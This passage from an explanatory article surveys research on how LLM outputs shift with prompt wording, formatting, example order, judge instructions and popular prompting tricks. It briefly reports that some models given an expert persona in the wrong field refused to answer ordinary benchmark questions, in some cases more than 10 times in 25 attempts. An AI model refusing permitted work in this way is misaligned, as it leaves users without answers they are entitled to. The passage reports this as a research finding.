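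Hua and colleagues also found the effect in an older model, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, which is closely related to the models in FormatSpread. The standard deviation of its scores across paraphrased prompts fell from 14.1 points with answer matching to 1.8 with the judge.

### Individual answers still change

The same paper contains the best evidence against reading its title too broadly. To check the judge, three students graded answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. Gemma-2 answered the three multiple-choice benchmarks and GPT-4.1-mini answered the other three. If sensitivity were purely a scoring error, almost every question would have kept the same grade across templates. Only 52% did on GPQA Diamond, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge, 68% on MATH and 73% across all six benchmarks.

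Hua and colleagues read these figures as evidence of stability, and the standard is strict, since one different grade out of 12 counts as a change. On MATH, the templates also came with different solved examples, so wording alone may not explain the changes there. Even so, the students found that the correctness of about a quarter of the answers depended on the template, and no matching rule was involved.

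This is compatible with Gemma-2's tiny standard deviation, because gains and losses cancel, as they did in the four-question example. If $p_i$ is again the share of prompts under which the model gets question $i$ right, and answers to different questions change independently, the standard deviation of the score on $n$ questions is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}$$

If 140 of 1,000 questions can go either way with even odds and the rest never change, the deviation of the average score is $\sqrt{140 \times 0.25}/1000$, or about 0.006. Gemma-2's deviation on ARC-Challenge was 0.005, and the students found that 14% of its sampled answers there changed. A longer test would make the average more stable, but not the individual answers.

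Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found the same pattern when they paraphrased the questions themselves. They tested 13 models with deterministic decoding and let the models answer in their own words. On factual questions, they accepted a grade only if at least three of four model judges agreed on it. GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of SimpleQA's questions right in their original wording, and 38.4% when the team took its most common result across all the wordings. Yet for 13.9% of the questions, the most common result differed from the original one. (The judges could also mark a question as not attempted, so some of these changes are between a wrong answer and no answer.)

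Part of the variation comes from paraphrases that change a question's meaning. On GSM8K's school maths problems, human annotators agreed 92.4% of the time with the software's check that a paraphrase kept the meaning. When the team kept only paraphrases that GPT-5 also approved, GPT-4.1's usual result differed from its result on the original wording for 2.0% of questions, down from 3.1%.

Newer models also show the effect, at least with a more artificial kind of change. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before each question. They ran every question 20 times with this padding and 20 times without it, and a model judge graded the answers. They used the runs without padding to estimate how much change chance alone would produce, and subtracted it.

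GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on each of four benchmarks. On GPQA, however, its chance of answering a given question correctly rose or fell by 4.9 points on average, and it fell by 12.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. Mistral Large 3's chance fell by 53.2 points on its worst-affected tenth of the same test. The models used no reasoning in these runs, or as little as they allowed, and more reasoning reduced the shifts but did not eliminate them. Neither rigid scoring nor ordinary randomness can account for these shifts.

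Whether these flipped answers matter depends on what the score is for. A benchmark designer wants to know which model is better overall, and can tolerate one answer changing from right to wrong if another changes from wrong to right. The appliance company, however, has to send each ticket somewhere. If two customers describe the same fault in different words, only one may reach a technician, even if overall accuracy stays at 92%.

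### The judge has a prompt too

A model judge's verdicts may depend on how its instructions are worded. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured this in *JudgeSense* for 25 judges from eight developers on 880 items. Each judge assessed every item twice under each of two wordings of the instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The effect of rewording is the rate at which a judge's verdicts agree when the wording stays the same, minus the rate at which they agree across the two wordings. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, gave a summary the same coherence rating 99.2% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 77.2% of the time when it changed, a difference of 22 points.

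The average drop in agreement was 18.1 points for rating coherence from 1 to 5, 5.7 for checking facts, 4.5 for picking the better of two responses and 3.4 for picking the more relevant of two passages. These averages exclude results from judges that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time, because such judges have less agreement to lose and can look misleadingly steady. The team had set 2 points as the smallest drop that mattered. After allowing for the similarity of models from the same developer, they could show that the drop exceeded 2 points only for coherence and fact-checking.

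Much of the coherence result comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to give inconsistent ratings. When the team reduced the ratings to high or low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. The study included no OpenAI judges, and nobody independently checked that the paired instructions mean the same thing.

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) varied the layout of the marking scheme that five LLM judges used to score responses from 1 to 5 at temperature 0. Listing the score descriptions from 5 down to 1, instead of from 1 up to 5, changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the dataset, and 32% to 46% of Qwen3 8B's. The study didn't repeat the scoring with an unchanged marking scheme, so some of these changes may be noise.

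The changed scores were not always worse. On the dataset where 46% of Qwen3 8B's scores changed, the correlation between the model's scores and human scores rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.52. There is no particular reason to treat the conventional order as the correct one, so a changed score is evidence of instability but not necessarily of a mistake.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) shows why the unchanged repeat matters. A judge's individual verdicts can also change while its average score stays stable. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature 0. Repeating the comparison unchanged moved the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) on 21.2% of prompts. Telling the judge to put accuracy first barely moved the overall score but changed the outcome on 26.9% of prompts, 6.7 points more than the average for unchanged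 repeats of the two setups.

This reply is weaker against Hua and colleagues than it first appears, because their judge had a reference answer and only had to decide whether another answer matched it. None of the four tasks in JudgeSense provides a reference answer, and deciding whether "Fifty years" matches "50 years" is much easier than rating a summary's coherence. Hua and colleagues' judge agreed closely with the students, with a kappa of 0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On NarrativeQA, whose answers are free-form phrases about stories, kappa fell to 0.67, but the students' agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.69.

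Even with reference answers, the choice of judge can affect the result. On ARC-Challenge, Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across templates when it marked its own answers, and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini marked them. The judge therefore probably caused most of that apparent sensitivity.

### When a format error is a real failure

A judge would accept "This looks like a refund request" as a correct label for a support ticket. But the company's program accepts only the single word "refund" as the answer, so it couldn't route the ticket. Answer matching is the right test for this use, provided the tester applies the same rule as the program.

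Many companies ask models for JSON, a text format with named fields that software can read. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.4 followed the required structure 99.97% of the time, and the median across 21 models was 97.5%. At that median rate, 125 of the company's 5,000 monthly tickets would need a second attempt. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model, produced invalid JSON for 13.2% of records.

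Constrained decoding can prevent many of these errors by blocking any token that would break the format. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that the method raised the share of valid outputs on five small models from 79–93% to 100%. But the method can't make the contents correct. In the Structured Output Benchmark, even models that followed the structure more than 97% of the time got 17% to 31% of the values wrong. Constrained decoding also can't enforce every rule, such as a requirement that two fields agree, so companies still check each output and ask the model again if it fails, as *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) notes.

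Format failures are easy to detect because the program can't read the reply, whereas a ticket with the wrong label in the right format raises no error. Testers should therefore count format failures and wrong labels separately. They should also distinguish between kinds of format failure. Common scoring methods treat a reply with no JSON the same as a correct answer wrapped in formatting marks, even though a programmer could strip out the marks with a line of code.

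Refusals also need a separate count. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the relevance of medical passages in JudgeSense, 1,000 calls produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 replies that the software couldn't interpret. Counting the last two together as formatting failures would give a failure rate of 41.7%, even though most of those calls were refusals.

### What each side has established

Hua and colleagues have shown that a large spread under answer matching is not, on its own, evidence that the model gave substantively different answers. This casts doubt on the largest figures from FormatSpread, including the 76-point spread, because Sclar and colleagues scored Llama 2 by comparing option probabilities. How much of that spread would remain under better scoring is unknown, since Hua and colleagues used different tasks and templates. Their results also don't show that scoring explains the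 effects of Brittlebench's typos and stray spaces, which damage the question as well as changing the form of the answer.

The other side has shown that better scoring doesn't make individual answers stable. The students' grades show this for two models from 2024 and 2025, and Zhang and colleagues' repeated runs show it for newer ones, though with padding that few users would type. With careful scoring, average accuracy often moves by only a point or two when the wording changes, so it can still separate models that are far apart. But a model that answered a question correctly once may still get it wrong when someone rephrases it.

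## Why do models react to differences that carry no meaning?

A clerk can ignore the difference between a colon and a dash, but a network trained to predict the next token would make worse predictions if it did, because layout is a useful clue to what follows. "Ticket:" with "Category:" on a new line looks like a form or a labelled dataset, where a single word probably follows. "Ticket - … | Category -" looks more like a row copied from a table, where the next cell might hold a code or a number.

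### Layout as a clue

On this account, a prompt both states a task and gives evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) similarly concludes from earlier work on few-shot prompting that prompts influence the task a model infers.

An experiment with separators supports this. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character between the solved examples in a prompt, trying 30 options such as a comma, a hash sign and a line break. On MMLU, the spread was 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 29 for Gemma-2 9B. GPT-4o averaged 69% but fell to 33% with a question mark, which was also Gemma-2's worst separator. (The team scored the answers with a standard software package, so part of these gaps may come from the scoring.)

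The researchers then added a line to the prompt that named the separator. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy across all separators rose from 29.9% to 57.8%. One would expect this gain if the model had not been reliably detecting where one example ended and the next began. But the researchers also stated in the new line that the questions were multiple-choice, which may account for some of the gain.

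Su and colleagues also looked for the effect inside the network. Models combine information from earlier tokens through a step called attention, which gives some tokens more weight than others. In a test that required looking up a word in a list of pairs, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Using line breaks instead of spaces raised what the team calls the relevant word's attention score by 25%. They compute this score by removing a token and measuring how much the output changes, so the increase shows that the relevant word had more influence, but not which step of the network was responsible.

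Models may also react to how familiar a layout is. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites evidence that a model's performance on rare patterns depends more on how often they appeared in its training text than on how hard they are. An unusual layout could therefore hurt performance even if any reader would find it clear. The same paper cites experiments by Webson and Pavlick in which models learned well from prompts with misleading instructions, so a prompt's meaning doesn't reliably predict how a model will respond to it. These findings don't show which layout will work best for a given model.

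### How solved examples bias the answer

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, traced much of GPT-3's instability with few-shot prompts to three biases towards particular answers.

Majority-label bias is a model's tendency to give the answer that appears most often among the examples in its prompt. On a test of factual recall with four examples, half the answers from the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 repeated one of the four example answers, although only a quarter should have. Recency bias is the tendency to give answers that appear near the end of the prompt. When the prompt contained three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, the same model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

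Common-token bias is a model's tendency to favour words that were frequent in its training text. When GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The more common a topic's name was on the web, the more often GPT-3 tended to choose it (a correlation of 0.67). If the appliance company had used GPT-3, the model might have labelled too many tickets "other" simply because "other" is a more common word than "refund". Models can also favour particular option letters. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, cites work that attributes models' uneven choices in multiple-choice tests to this bias.

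These biases often shift all the probabilities in one direction, but the model can still tell the cases apart. With one film-review prompt, GPT-3 gave many negative reviews a probability above 0.5 of being positive, so it misclassified them at the usual cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.68, its accuracy was 94%.

### Correcting the bias with a blank input

Finding that cut-off normally takes labelled data. Zhao and colleagues avoided the need for it with contextual calibration, which puts a meaningless input such as "N/A" into the template and records the model's answer. An unbiased model would split its probability evenly, but with one prompt containing two examples, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive.

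If $p_c$ is the probability of answer $c$ for a real input and $b_c$ is its probability for the blank one, the corrected probability is

$$q_c = \frac{p_c/b_c}{\sum_k p_k/b_k}$$

Suppose the model rates the blank input 0.7 positive and a real review 0.6 positive:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Blank input | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Real review | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Real divided by blank | 0.86 | 1.33 |
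| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The correction changes the answer from positive to negative because the review's positive score, 0.6, is lower than the 0.7 the model gives a blank input. With two possible answers, the method amounts to moving the cut-off from 0.5 to the blank input's score.

The benefit of calibration depended on how biased the model was to begin with. On a news-topic task with four examples, calibration raised the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3's accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9%, and the standard deviation across different sets of examples fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. On film reviews, where the model already scored 93.6%, accuracy rose by less than a point. In a few cases the variation increased slightly.

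A blank input isn't always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" in both slots, the model leans towards "yes" just because the two texts match. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) uses random words from the task's own texts instead, but *Batch Calibration* found that this also failed on the question task. Like POSIX, both methods need access to the model's probabilities.

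### Why the order of examples matters

Recency bias implies that reordering the same examples can change a model's answers. Zhao and colleagues found that reordering four example film reviews could raise the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 orders of four examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Most of the bad orders made the model give one label far too often, as the bias account predicts. The team also found better orders without using any correct answers. They had the model write its own test inputs, then chose orders that spread its predictions evenly across the labels. This raised the largest GPT-2's accuracy on film reviews from 66.8% to 81.8%.

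But recency bias can't be the whole explanation. If every model favoured the last label, the same sequences of positive and negative examples should work well for all of them. Lu and colleagues found almost no agreement between models; for example, the rank correlation between the orders that suited the 2.7-billion-weight GPT-3 and those that suited the 175-billion-weight version was 0.05. Calibration raised accuracy, but accuracy still varied widely between orders.

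The effect is much smaller in newer models. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models with up to 27 billion weights, and GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model. They gave each model ten sets of examples in ten orders. Scores varied with an average standard deviation of 2.0 points when the order changed and 2.3 when the examples changed. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation of 2.0 implies a gap of about six points between the best and worst of ten orders, compared with 39 points in Zhao and colleagues' test. GPT-5 nano was slightly more sensitive to order than average, at 2.3 points. Good orders were still specific to a task, since the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than average on another.

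The architecture may be part of the cause. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, uses each token's position as well as its identity, so moving an example changes the computation even if its text stays the same. *The Illusion of Replacement* cites an experiment by Youn and colleagues, who could not make a model reliably ignore order through prompting and formatting and had to modify the mechanism that handles position.

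### How a small difference travels through the network

These accounts all start from the prompt or the training text, but *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) starts from the network's internal numbers. Changing a prompt's layout changes its tokens, and the network turns each token into a vector that it updates layer by layer. The updated vector is called a hidden state, and the one at the last position determines the next token.

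Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states that two equivalent prompts produce at the same layer, and let $\pi(y \mid h)$ be the probability of next token $y$. The gradient, written $\nabla_h$, records how fast the log probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. A first-order Taylor expansion treats the function as a straight line near $h_0$:

$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^\top (h_1 - h_0)$$

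The product of two vectors can never exceed the product of their lengths, which gives a limit on the change:

$$|\Delta \log \pi| \lesssim \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|h_1 - h_0\|$$

If the gradient had length 0.05 and the states were 70 apart, the limit would be 3.5, so the token could be 33 times as likely under one prompt as under the other.

Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 models, using 12 templates from the ProSA study. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but too slowly to stop the limit from rising. In an image classifier, by contrast, pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models fail to group equivalent prompts and so have to learn each wording separately.

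A high limit does not mean that a large change will occur, because the actual change also depends on the angle between the gradient and the difference in states. If the two are perpendicular, the change is zero to first order. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02, so the actual change could be a small fraction of the limit. A low limit would be more informative because it would guarantee stability as long as the states were close enough for the straight-line approximation to hold, which may not be the case at a distance of 70.

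The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. They did not do this for the language models, since a distance of 70 would then be impossible. If hidden states get longer from layer to layer, the distance between them can grow even when the angle between them doesn't.

To test whether the distance causes the sensitivity, Liu and Chu ran one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from an equivalent prompt, and let the network finish. On Qwen1.5 4B, the average difference in log probability between the two prompts was 2.49 without the replacement. It fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 at the halfway point and 0.73 at three quarters. The replacement at three quarters reduced a typical 12-fold difference in probability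 to a 2-fold one. All 11 models showed the same pattern.

This shows that the replaced state carries much of the difference. That is expected, because copying one prompt's internal state into another's run should make the outputs more alike, and more so when fewer layers remain. The test doesn't separate the effect of the difference's size from the effect of its direction. To separate them, the team could have moved the state an equal distance in a random direction and checked whether the answer changed as much.

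Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", which prompts the model to give a letter, while others end with the last option and contain no request for a letter. Part of the measured difference may therefore come from the scoring problem that Hua and colleagues identified.

The distances do fit one result from Brittlebench. Typos usually moved the hidden state furthest, stray spaces and punctuation less, and paraphrases least. Liu and Chu suggest that a typo breaks a familiar word into different tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens intact. They also tested whether replacing words or moving them has the larger effect, but their main text and an appendix contradict each other. None of the models had more than 4 billion weights, and several date from 2019 to 2023, so the measurements are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

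### Changes in how words combine

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of models, testing 50 open ones with up to 72 billion weights. They measured how groups of words jointly affect the answer. For example, in "He is a green hand", "green" and "hand" together mean "beginner", which neither means alone.

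To find a group's joint effect, the team masked words and recorded $v$, the log odds of the correct answer. The effect of a group $S$ is

$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(S')$$

where $v(S')$ is the score with only the words in $S'$ visible. Suppose the score is 0 with both words masked, 0.2 with only "green", 0.1 with only "hand" and 1.5 with both. The joint effect is 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.2. The effects of all groups always add up to the model's output. This is a fact of algebra, and it would hold for any function, so it doesn't prove that the model computes its answer this way. More usefully, the team found that a few per cent of the groups were enough to reproduce the output closely.

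They then compared these effects across five templates that differed only in details such as "Answers" versus "ANSWERS" or "A." versus "A)". For each important group, they divided the change in its effect by the average size of the two effects. The result is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the effect changes sign. One question asked which animal does not lay eggs. Writing "Answers" in capitals changed the effect of "lay" and "eggs" only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model switched to a wrong answer.

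Average scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5 72B Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral 7B. Even the most stable model's score is equivalent to an effect shrinking by more than three quarters. Most effects were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. But the measure counts every change of sign as 2, whether the effect went from 0.9 to −0.9 or from 0.11 to −0.01, so it can exaggerate small changes.

Qin and colleagues linked four factors to lower sensitivity:

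- Instruction-tuned models nearly always scored lower than the base models they came from.
- Within a model series, larger models scored lower.
- Dense models, which use all their weights for every token, scored lower than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. A change of template may send the same word to different parts.
- Solved examples lowered the score, and for most models the first example helped most.

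All four mainly stabilized the effects of small groups of words, which were already the most stable. The effects of groups containing more than two thirds of the words remained about as unstable as before.

### Do size and instruction tuning help or not?

In other studies, larger or instruction-tuned models were sometimes more sensitive. Chatterjee and colleagues found that instruction tuning often increased sensitivity, as measured by their index, POSIX. For paraphrases of open-ended requests, the index was 0.25 for the base Llama 2 7B and 0.66 for the chat version. The 7-billion-weight OLMo was more sensitive on MMLU than the 1-billion-weight one. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) used the same index and also found that ordinary instruction tuning often made models more sensitive. In Su and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 70B was only slightly steadier than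 the 8B model on MMLU, and less steady on CommonsenseQA.

Some of the conflict may arise because the measures count different things. POSIX uses the probability of one exact answer, so it penalises a model that puts most of its probability on a single phrasing. For example, a tuned model might give "50" a probability of 0.95 under one wording of a question, but under another give 0.95 to "Fifty" and only 0.04 to "50". The log ratio for "50" is then 3.2. For a base model that moves between 0.5 and 0.4, it is only 0.2. The tuned model looks far more sensitive, even though both models are right each time. Qin and colleagues rescale the effects for each question before comparing them, which removes differences in overall size. Su and colleagues report the spread, which a single bad separator can widen.

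The kind of change also matters. For template changes on MMLU, which are closest to Qin and colleagues' main test, POSIX also fell with instruction tuning in three of four model pairs. But this isn't conclusive, because Qin and colleagues repeated their analysis with paraphrases and reordered instructions on open-ended tasks and found the same four factors. A factor can also lower sensitivity but leave most of it in place, since even their steadiest model scored 1.27 out of 2.

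The studies agree that solved examples reduce sensitivity. In Chatterjee and colleagues' test, adding one example cut the base Mistral 7B's sensitivity to template changes on MMLU from 1.22 to 0.20. This fits the idea that models use layout as a clue, since an example shows the model directly what kind of text should follow and leaves less to infer from punctuation. The instruction-tuned Mistral's sensitivity fell only slightly, from 1.46 to 1.39.

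## What does tuning a prompt by hand involve, and do the usual techniques help?

People who tune a prompt by hand write a version, read some outputs, change the wording and try again. Common advice includes being polite, promising the model a tip and telling it that it is an expert. Researchers have tested much of this advice.

### What people do when they tune a prompt

Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023) asked ten non-experts to improve a cooking chatbot while thinking aloud. The participants used BotDesigner, a tool for designing chatbot prompts without writing code, according to Chuniversiteit's summary of the study. They tried changes as they thought of them and rarely tested systematically, although the tool supported it. Many abandoned a promising prompt after a single failure. A prompt that works 80% of the time fails its first trial one time in five, so people who do this will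 regularly discard good prompts.

Even experienced developers can be unsure how a model will respond to a prompt, and they disagree about which techniques help. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, interviewed 20 developers about the last prompt they had built into software. Six worked in academia, and most of the others worked at large technology companies or start-ups. The median participant had programmed for 8.5 years and had written ten such prompts. All of them had learned how their model behaved by running prompts and looking at the results, but 11 said they weren't always confident in their conclusions. Nine put solved examples in their prompts to get better results, while three avoided examples because they thought the model would copy them too closely.

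One developer, who had written more than 100 prompts, wanted a model to explain code in simple terms. Telling it to write for a sixth grader made the explanations long-winded. Adding that sixth graders don't really like reading made them shorter, but the developer couldn't say why.

Eight participants had seen a prompt get worse during development, often because the model stopped following an old instruction when they added a new one. Six described trying more or less random changes to fix errors. One participant tested each prompt on three or four examples by hand, and on 50 to 100 once a proper test was in place. Four examples are too few to distinguish a good prompt from a mediocre one, since a prompt with 80% accuracy gets all four right only 41% of the time, and one with 60% accuracy does so 13% of the time.

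These recollections come from people the team found partly through its own contacts, and they concern models from 2024 and earlier. Liang and colleagues expect prompts to become less fragile as models improve, but they think developers will still have to learn how a model behaves by running it.

### When the standard changes during the work

Tuning also requires someone to decide which outputs are good, and people often change their minds about this as they read the outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this in nine industry practitioners testing a prompt that extracted names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. The practitioners used EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 suggests criteria for a good output and writes automatic checks for each one. The user marks a sample of outputs good or bad, and the tool keeps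 the checks that agree best with those marks.

Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while marking, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Some added a criterion after seeing a kind of mistake they hadn't imagined, and others reinterpreted an existing one. Two participants first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often this happened, they decided to accept outputs in which most entities were proper nouns. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier marks. Another, who had chosen criteria before reading any outputs, said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

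Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled if the participants had worked for longer than one session, because people were adapting their criteria to the model's outputs, and a new model or prompt produces different outputs. Nine people doing one unfamiliar task are not enough evidence to be sure. The appliance company could have the same problem. Its staff may label the first few broken-blender tickets "fault" and later decide that anyone who asks for money back belongs under "refund". If the new rule changes the correct label on 10 of the 200 test tickets, a prompt's score can change by up to five percentage points even if the prompt stays the same.

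### How much work it takes

Measurements of the labour are patchy. In a user study, *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) compared a basic editing tool with one that helps people create test cases as they revise. Participants saved about four versions of their prompt with either tool (3.88 and 4.31 on average), but they built test sets of 14 items with the second tool and 8 with the basic one. Even 14 is far fewer than the 50 to 100 cases that Liang and colleagues' participant wanted.

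*Promptile* (2026) tested a tool that retrieves fragments of earlier prompts for reuse. Participants typed less but spent about 6% longer composing each prompt. That difference is small relative to the variation in the data, so the tool seems to have replaced typing with choosing and editing, without clearly saving time.

Developers sometimes resend a prompt without revising it. *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* (2025) examined logs of about 108,000 pairs of consecutive requests that developers made to a code-editing feature. In about 22,000 pairs (20%), the developer resent the identical prompt within ten minutes. Some may have been applying one instruction to several pieces of code, but others were presumably hoping for a better answer to the same request. None of these figures covers the months over which a company has to maintain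 a prompt. Neglecting that maintenance builds up what Dingler calls prompt debt.

### Does politeness help?

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested popular prompting advice in *Prompting Science Report 1*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, asking each question 100 times with each of four prompts at a temperature of 0.

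The team collected 100 answers to each question and used three standards for how many had to be right for the model to pass. With the benchmark's usual prompt, GPT-4o passed about 47% of the questions when a majority of answers had to be right, 36% when at least 90 did, and 30% when all 100 did. A majority is a sensible standard for a program that asks several times and takes the most common answer, but a program that can't tolerate any error needs the strictest standard.

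Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's result under the strictest standard is not significantly better than the 25% expected from guessing, but that baseline is too high. Someone who guessed afresh each time would have almost no chance of being right 100 times in a row, and would score close to zero under all three standards. Only someone who picked one letter for each question and repeated it every time would be expected to score 25%.

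The usual prompt includes an instruction on how to phrase the answer. Removing that instruction cut GPT-4o's score by 8.6 points under the strictest standard but by only 1.5 points under the majority standard, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The instruction seems to have made the model more consistent on questions it usually got right, without helping it answer many new ones.

To test politeness, the team began the prompt with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". "Please" raised GPT-4o's rate of correct answers by 61 points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another. Over the whole test, these effects largely cancelled out. The two versions scored the same under the strictest standard, and "I order" led by a statistically insignificant 4 points under the majority standard. With GPT-4o-mini, "please" led by a significant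 6.6 points under the majority standard.

The swings on the most affected questions are more than eight times their standard errors, too large to be explained by sampling noise. Probably two answers were nearly tied, and changing a few words reversed their order. Whatever the cause, a user can't know in advance which wording will produce the right answer to a particular question.

### Written reasoning, threats, tips and personas

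The second report in the series tested the advice to have a model "think step by step" before answering. According to Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*, models without built-in reasoning improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable. Reasoning models, which developers have already trained to work through a problem before answering, gained very little and took 20% to 80% longer.

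Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that models tend to do better if you threaten them. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (2025), the Wharton team tested this and similar claims on five models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini. They compared a plain prompt with eight additions, including threats to punch the model or kick a puppy, tips of a thousand or a trillion dollars, and a story about a mother's cancer treatment. Each model answered the GPQA questions and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, 25 times per prompt.

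That makes 40 comparisons with the plain prompt on each benchmark. Five differences were statistically significant on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro, while a 5% threshold would produce about two on each by chance. The effects were usually small, and some of the larger ones were harmful. One prompt was written as an email warning that the model would be shut down if it failed. The two Gemini models sometimes replied to the email instead of answering the question, and their MMLU-Pro scores dropped sharply. The largest gain was nearly 10 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash with the cancer story, and no other model had a comparable gain from that story.

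The report also gives swings of up to 36 points on individual questions, but these are much weaker evidence than the swings in the politeness test. With 25 runs per prompt, the difference between two prompts on one question has a standard error of up to 14 points. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, noise alone would produce a swing of 36 points on about two of the 198 questions.

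For the fourth report, the team told six models to answer as various characters, from a physics expert to a toddler. The test covered nearly 500 difficult questions in science, engineering and law, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal. Expert personas did not consistently improve accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. Playing a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six models. When the persona was an expert in the wrong field, models sometimes refused to answer for lack of expertise, in some cases more than 10 times in 25 attempts. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, still recommends personas for changing the tone of a response, which accuracy tests don't measure.

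In *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2025) also had trouble reproducing the benefits of well-known techniques. They tested six, including step-by-step reasoning, emotional appeals, expert roles, and making the model reread or rephrase the question, on seven models, from BLOOM to GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They checked the benchmark questions by hand and found almost no statistically significant differences. A test on a subset of questions can miss a gain of a point or two, so these results don't prove that the techniques do nothing, but they do count against the large, general improvements for which the techniques became popular.

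Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Brittlebench provides the closest newer figures. Its most harmful added persona, emotional appeal or similar material lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 1.6 points. For a recent model, it is safest to assume that such phrases do little on average and that only a test can reveal an exception.

### Supplying information the model lacks

The instruction "If the customer asks for money back, choose refund, even if the product is broken" explains how the appliance company sorts its tickets, while "You are a world-class support agent" does not. A new clerk would also need the refund rule, and asking what a new clerk would need is a useful way to distinguish missing information from a trick of phrasing.

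Several of the developers interviewed by Liang and colleagues had traced errors to instructions that left out something a colleague would have filled in, and they found such gaps hard to predict before seeing the model go wrong. One estimated that only 20% of the requirements were clear at the start and that the rest came from watching outputs. The rule about dates that Errica and colleagues added to their classification prompt filled a similar gap. *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of research on prompting, concludes that more detailed specifications and suitable constraints can improve results considerably. *The Prompt Report* (2024) concludes from a case study of manual tuning that whoever writes the prompt should work with someone who knows the subject, because that person knows what the output ought to be. At the appliance company, this would be whoever handles the refunds.

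Solved examples can also supply information, such as where the border between two categories lies. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, a study from October 2026 that used the much older GPT-4o-mini, measured how much they help. The team tested 200 questions from each of six datasets, using four approaches:

- instructions alone
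- the same 100, 200 or 300 solved examples in every prompt
- the five examples most similar to each question, retrieved from a pool of 100, 200 or 300
- instructions that software had rewritten after studying the model's errors on 100, 200 or 300 examples

The table gives the accuracy for instructions alone and for the best version of each other approach on each dataset.

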